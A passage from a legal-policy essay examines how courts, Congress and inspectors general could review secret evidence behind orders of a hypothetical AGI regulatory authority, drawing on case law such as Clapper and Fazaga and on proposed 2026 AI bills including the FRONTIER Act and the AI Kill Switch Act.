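| Procedure | Often the developer, since the authority can't prove urgency | Often the authority, if the secret pages show urgency |
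| Facts | The developer if the judge excludes the evidence, the authority if she dismisses the claim | The authority, unless the file has a visible flaw |
| Improper motive | The authority, unless the public pages give it away | Usually the authority, which chose what to file |

The government could show the judge the tests but claim the state secrets privilege over the intelligence reports. Section 1327 preserves the privilege, and after *Fazaga* a clause that lets judges read secrets does not by itself remove it. Officials who had read the whole record could then choose which secrets the judge saw, and might withhold a report suggesting that the theft was unlikely. Congress could reduce this temptation by barring the authority from relying on any subject about which it has withheld evidence.

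### Checking tests and machine-written analysis

Judges are especially reluctant to question scientific predictions. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), a case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court held that a court reviewing an agency's prediction "at the frontiers of science" must generally be at its most deferential. An AGI authority would cite this holding whenever its own predictions were challenged in court.

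Even so, a judge with no technical training could look for several things in the test reports:

- whether the testers used the model named in the order, and which version
- whether they decided beforehand what would count as success
- whether they switched off the safeguards or gave the model human help
- whether the figures in the finding match those in the logs
- whether the board saw the failed attempts as well as the successful ones

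She could also calculate the uncertainty in the test results. If the model completed a cyberattack in seven of ten attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. That result supports a finding that the model can carry out such attacks, but not a finding that it nearly always succeeds.

Courts have rejected technical evidence on grounds like these. In 1994 the D.C. Circuit overturned the Environmental Protection Agency's decision to list an industrial chemical as high-risk, because the agency had used a general computer model of air pollution that did not fit how that chemical behaves. Manufacturers who knew the chemical and could read the agency's analysis had pointed out the problem. But a judge reviewing the authority's tests by herself would have to spot a similar mismatch without such help.

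It is also unclear whether the 300 pages of machine-written analysis give the board's own reasons, as *Chenery* requires. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that the official who decides a case must consider the evidence, though a later ruling in the same litigation discouraged judges from questioning officials about how they had reached their decisions. If the board adopted the analysis in writing, most judges would probably accept it, as they accept work by junior staff. They should be more careful if the minutes show that the board voted an hour after receiving the analysis.

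Citations are the easiest part of such an analysis to check. If a law clerk with a clearance checks 60 at random and all of them support the text, the error rate across all the citations is probably below 5%. The judge can also ask which AI system wrote the analysis. A model made by a rival developer, or an earlier version of the model under investigation, would be a questionable choice. She can't tell whether the system's explanation reflects how it reached its conclusion, and at present AI researchers often can't either.

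### Who controls an insulated body's secrets

The hypothetical has so far treated "the government" as one party, but Congress would have insulated the authority from the president, who largely controls secrecy. No court has ruled on how such insulation and the president's control of secrecy interact, so what follows is inference from the existing rules.

Under Obama's executive order, the authority's officials could classify information only if the president designated them or one of their superiors. The president can designate the head of an independent agency, as Obama did in 2009 with the chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but can also revoke the designation. Much of the record would also come from other agencies. If the 500 pages of intelligence came from the CIA and the National Security Agency, the board would normally need those agencies' consent to declassify the pages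 or pass them on.

The state secrets privilege has similar limits. The authority's chair could probably make the formal claim of privilege over the authority's own tests, since judges have accepted claims from the heads of agencies outside the cabinet. But unless Congress let the authority conduct its own lawsuits, the attorney general, whom the president can dismiss at will, would also have to approve the claim.

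Suppose the board halts a run by a developer whom the president favours. The director of national intelligence could claim the privilege over the reports on which the board relied, and the order might then fail for lack of evidence. Or the president could declassify only the pages that make the board look foolish. The board's protection from dismissal would be no help against either move. (That protection may not last in any case. In *Seila Law* (2020), the Supreme Court struck down similar protection for the single director of a consumer agency, and boards with several members have fared badly there since.)

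The president's control can also be useful, because a board that classifies its own mistakes cannot stop a president from publishing them.

Congress could write separate secrecy rules for the authority. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, much information about nuclear weapons is secret by statute, whether or not an official has classified it. Congress had the Atomic Energy Commission, an independent agency, decide what was safe to publish. But the commission needed the Defense Department's agreement on data that mainly concerned the military use of weapons, and the president settled disagreements. A similar law for AI would probably need a similar tie-breaker. The Supreme Court wrote in *Egan* that the president's power to control national security information exists apart from any grant by Congress, so a law that let the board publish secrets over the president's objection would invite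 a constitutional challenge.

### When the authority runs the project itself

Suppose the authority builds the model itself. The board votes to deploy it across the federal government, although a classified estimate puts the chance of an accident that kills a million people at one in a thousand. The authority hasn't ordered any company to do anything, so there is no obvious plaintiff.

A plaintiff in federal court needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that let the government intercept the messages of foreigners abroad, because they regularly talked to people the government seemed likely to target. Justice Alito, writing for five justices, held that a future injury must be "certainly impending", and that theirs depended on a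 series of guesses. The government would have to target their contacts, use this law instead of another, get the surveillance court's approval, succeed in intercepting messages and pick up the plaintiffs' own among them. The money the plaintiffs had spent to avoid being overheard did not count, because they had chosen to spend it. Justice Breyer, in dissent, thought the interception was as likely as most future events that people predict by common sense.

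The plaintiffs objected that if they couldn't sue, nobody could. Alito replied that this was no reason to find standing, and that others could bring challenges, including criminal defendants, whom the government had to notify before using such evidence against them. It emerged afterward that prosecutors had not been notifying defendants in many of those cases, and the Justice Department changed its practice later in 2013. A deployment by the AGI authority might have no equivalent of those defendants.

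People who sue to prevent a feared catastrophe have done badly in court. In 2008 two men sued the Department of Energy and others in federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a physics experiment near Geneva, because they feared it would create a black hole and destroy the earth. The Ninth Circuit held in 2010 that a speculative fear of future harm did not give them standing.

The authority's own estimate would make its opponents' fear much less speculative. In 2006 the D.C. Circuit let an environmental group challenge a rule on a chemical that damages the ozone layer, although the rule gave each person only about a 1 in 200,000 chance of a non-fatal skin cancer. The group had nearly half a million members, so two to four of them would probably fall ill. A one in a thousand chance of an AI accident that killed a million of about 340 million Americans at random would give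 each person about a 1 in 340,000 chance of dying. A group of half a million people would lose one or two members on average.

That average leaves out an important difference. A few members of the environmental group would very likely have become ill, whereas the AI accident has a 99.9% chance of never happening. The D.C. Circuit has since required a substantial probability of harm, at least outside environmental cases, and one in a thousand may not be enough. Still, it would be strange to let a group sue over a few expected cases of skin cancer but not over a similar number of expected deaths.

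A more basic problem is that the group could not do this sum, because the estimate is classified. In *Clapper*, Alito rejected the idea that the government should tell the judge in private whether it was monitoring the plaintiffs. He reasoned that the plaintiffs had to prove standing themselves, and that a terrorist could learn from the outcome whether he was a target. The second reason is much weaker here, because a ruling that the group may sue would reveal only that the board had found a risk above some minimum. But the group would still have to prove standing, and a court that followed *Clapper* would probably dismiss the suit without reading the estimate.

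### What the AI bills say about review

Members of Congress have proposed giving officials some of the powers in this hypothetical. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model. The House referred it to committees on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The same day, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran announced the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which would give the homeland security secretary a similar power. In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating.

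| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stops a model | Commerce secretary | Homeland security secretary | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| When | A catastrophic risk is present or impending | A serious incident has already occurred | The model could cause over $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries |
| Reasons for the company | A written finding in any final order | None required | The department must argue its case in court |
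| Test in court | Arbitrary and capricious | None stated | "Without deference" to the department |
| If the court does nothing | The order lapses unless renewed | The order stays in force | The model goes ahead |

Neither House bill has a rule for how courts should handle classified evidence, although both would produce some. The homeland security secretary must consult the director of national intelligence, and the commerce secretary may send Congress a classified annex. Judges would have to rely on general law. In the 2004 case about pilots' licences, the D.C. Circuit held that courts reviewing an agency's decision have inherent authority to read classified evidence without showing it to the challenger. A developer would cite Gorsuch's doubts about secret evidence in the TikTok case, and could add that Congress knows how to authorise such evidence, as it did in section 1327.

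Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could demand a hearing before the Commerce Department, where the secretary must prove the case and hand over "all information on which the Secretary relied in issuing the order". The Act makes no exception for classified material, so a literal reading would give the developer in the hypothetical all 1,700 pages. The government would reply that nobody may see secrets without a clearance, and that under *Fazaga* Congress must speak clearly to displace the state secrets privilege. Both arguments are respectable, and Congress should settle the point before anyone has to litigate it in an emergency.

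The timing also favours the government. The secretary can first issue a provisional order for up to 45 days, based on a preliminary determination and without notice if the danger is too close. No court may review it until the secretary makes a final order, except to hear a claim that the section, or the secretary's structure or authority under the Act, is unconstitutional. A provisional order that lapses would therefore never face ordinary review, even if it had ruined a training run. Final orders last 90 days, and the secretary can renew them on a new finding. A court would have to move fast to finish reviewing one order before another replaced it, though the bill requires judges to expedite these cases.

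If a developer disobeys an order, the Justice Department can seek penalties of $10 million a day, and the developer cannot challenge the validity of a final order in that case. So the government does not have to prove that the model is dangerous, even when it brings the case.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office explains that no federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk except under the bill. Officials therefore could not easily switch to a more secretive statute when this one became inconvenient.

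The AI Kill Switch Act is simpler and gives the company less recourse. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and if the secretary doesn't respond within five days, the request is treated as refused. The company can also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. The bill doesn't set a standard of review, so the court would presumably apply the APA's arbitrary-and-capricious standard. The order in the hypothetical would probably be unlawful under this bill, which requires that an incident has already happened and doesn't count results from structured testing.

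Anthropic's draft reverses the usual default. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to present its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, and that no other agency could suspend a model. If the government withheld its best evidence as a state secret, it would lose. That protects developers from what happened to Anthropic, but the more secret the evidence of danger, the harder it would be to stop the model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports another objection, by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, that the judge would have to consider the harm of blocking the model but the draft doesn't mention the harm that allowing it might cause. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the text did not include everything the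 company would like to see in law, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were also negotiating a bill that would let the government block some models and let the company sue. They had published no text by mid-September, and the extent of the government's power was still under discussion, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Senator Mark Warner's bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency their models at least 21 days before release (summarised in PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, 2026). The agency's tests are likely to be classified, so his bill could create many records like the one in the hypothetical.

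The FRONTIER Act would not help against a project the authority ran itself. It regulates developers operating in commerce, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government".

### Choices for Congress

Congress could require the authority to publish its legal reasoning, including how it reads the statute and what test it applies. This would have few drawbacks, and it would let outsiders contest the questions on which judges owe the authority no deference. The main objection is that legal reasoning can give away facts. If the authority announced that its statute covers models trained to imitate another model's answers, it would reveal that it had probably found somebody doing this. Congress addressed a similar problem in the USA Freedom Act, which requires the government to release important surveillance court opinions with redactions or, failing that,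 a summary.

A duty to publish a risk estimate before a deployment could also help plaintiffs establish standing. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court let voters sue because they had not received information that Congress had entitled them to. If the authority failed to publish an estimate, someone who wanted it might be able to sue on the same basis, even if *Clapper* prevented a challenge to the deployment itself. The Court has since become stricter about such claims, so the plaintiff would probably have to explain how the information would be useful to them.

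Mandatory summaries would do more for a developer. The authority would have to describe its secret evidence well enough for the developer to answer it, and could not rely on evidence it refused to describe. In the hypothetical, the date and version of the tests would have been enough. Summaries take time to write and clear, and the Treasury complained about the number of people it had designated, but the authority would issue far fewer orders. The serious objection is that the rule would restrict the authority most when the danger is greatest. If the only evidence of an imminent theft came from one spy, the authority would have to expose the spy or let the run continue. An exception for emergencies would answer this objection if it expired after a few weeks and a judge had to approve any extension.

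Permanent cleared advocates, with engineers on their staff, could read the classified part of the record. They would know the authority's methods from earlier cases and notice when it changed them. They would cost money, and like Britain's special advocates, they could not freely ask the developer about what they had read. More seriously, they would depend on the executive branch for their clearances, so a president could remove an effective one. Congress could forbid dismissal without cause, but *Egan* makes it doubtful that a court would restore a clearance. Advocates also can't sue on behalf of a public that has no standing. For advocates to challenge the authority's own deployments, Congress would have to make the authority seek a court's approval first, as the government does for surveillance, and some judges would doubt that approving a deployment is a court's job.

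Automatic review dates are attractive because AI changes quickly. Orders could lapse after 90 days, as in the FRONTIER Act, and classification could lapse too. At present an official who can't set an earlier date normally classifies a document for ten years, by which time tests of a 2026 model will be mainly of historical interest. But repeated deadlines burden both sides, and officials can get used to renewing everything. From 2006 the surveillance court renewed its order for the bulk collection of Americans' phone records about every 90 days, and the programme continued until Congress ended it in 2015. Renewal is a much stronger check if the authority has to produce new tests each time.

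Some would leave the secret part of the review to inspectors general and congressional committees instead of courts. Inspectors general and committees don't need a plaintiff with standing, and they can question staff and ask for documents an agency would rather not rely on. After finding the errors in the applications to monitor Carter Page, the Justice Department's inspector general examined a sample of 29 others. The FBI could produce supporting files for 25 of them, and he found apparent errors or unsupported statements in all 25, each of which a judge had approved. The department later judged nearly all of the errors immaterial. The Senate Intelligence Committee wrote a report of more than 6,700 pages on the CIA's secret prisons while courts were dismissing lawsuits about them.

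The strongest objection to relying on inspectors general and congressional committees is that neither can order an agency to change its conduct. The Senate published only a summary of its report on CIA detention and interrogation, in 2014, and the detainees it described could not use the rest to win compensation. Inspectors general are also easy to remove. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, and a judge ruled that September that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. Committee oversight depends on what members care about and on which party controls the chamber. The FRONTIER Act would send emergency orders to the commerce and judiciary committees but not to the intelligence committees, which have the most experience with secret records.

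If the authority orders a developer to stop a run, the developer should keep its right to go to court, because only a court can lift the order. When the authority deploys a model of its own, an inspector general with engineers on staff will probably be a better check than a lawsuit, which a judge is likely to dismiss for lack of standing. Congress could strengthen that check by barring deployment until the inspector general has reported to the committees. The drawback would be delay, which the authority would resist most if it believed a foreign rival was about to deploy first.
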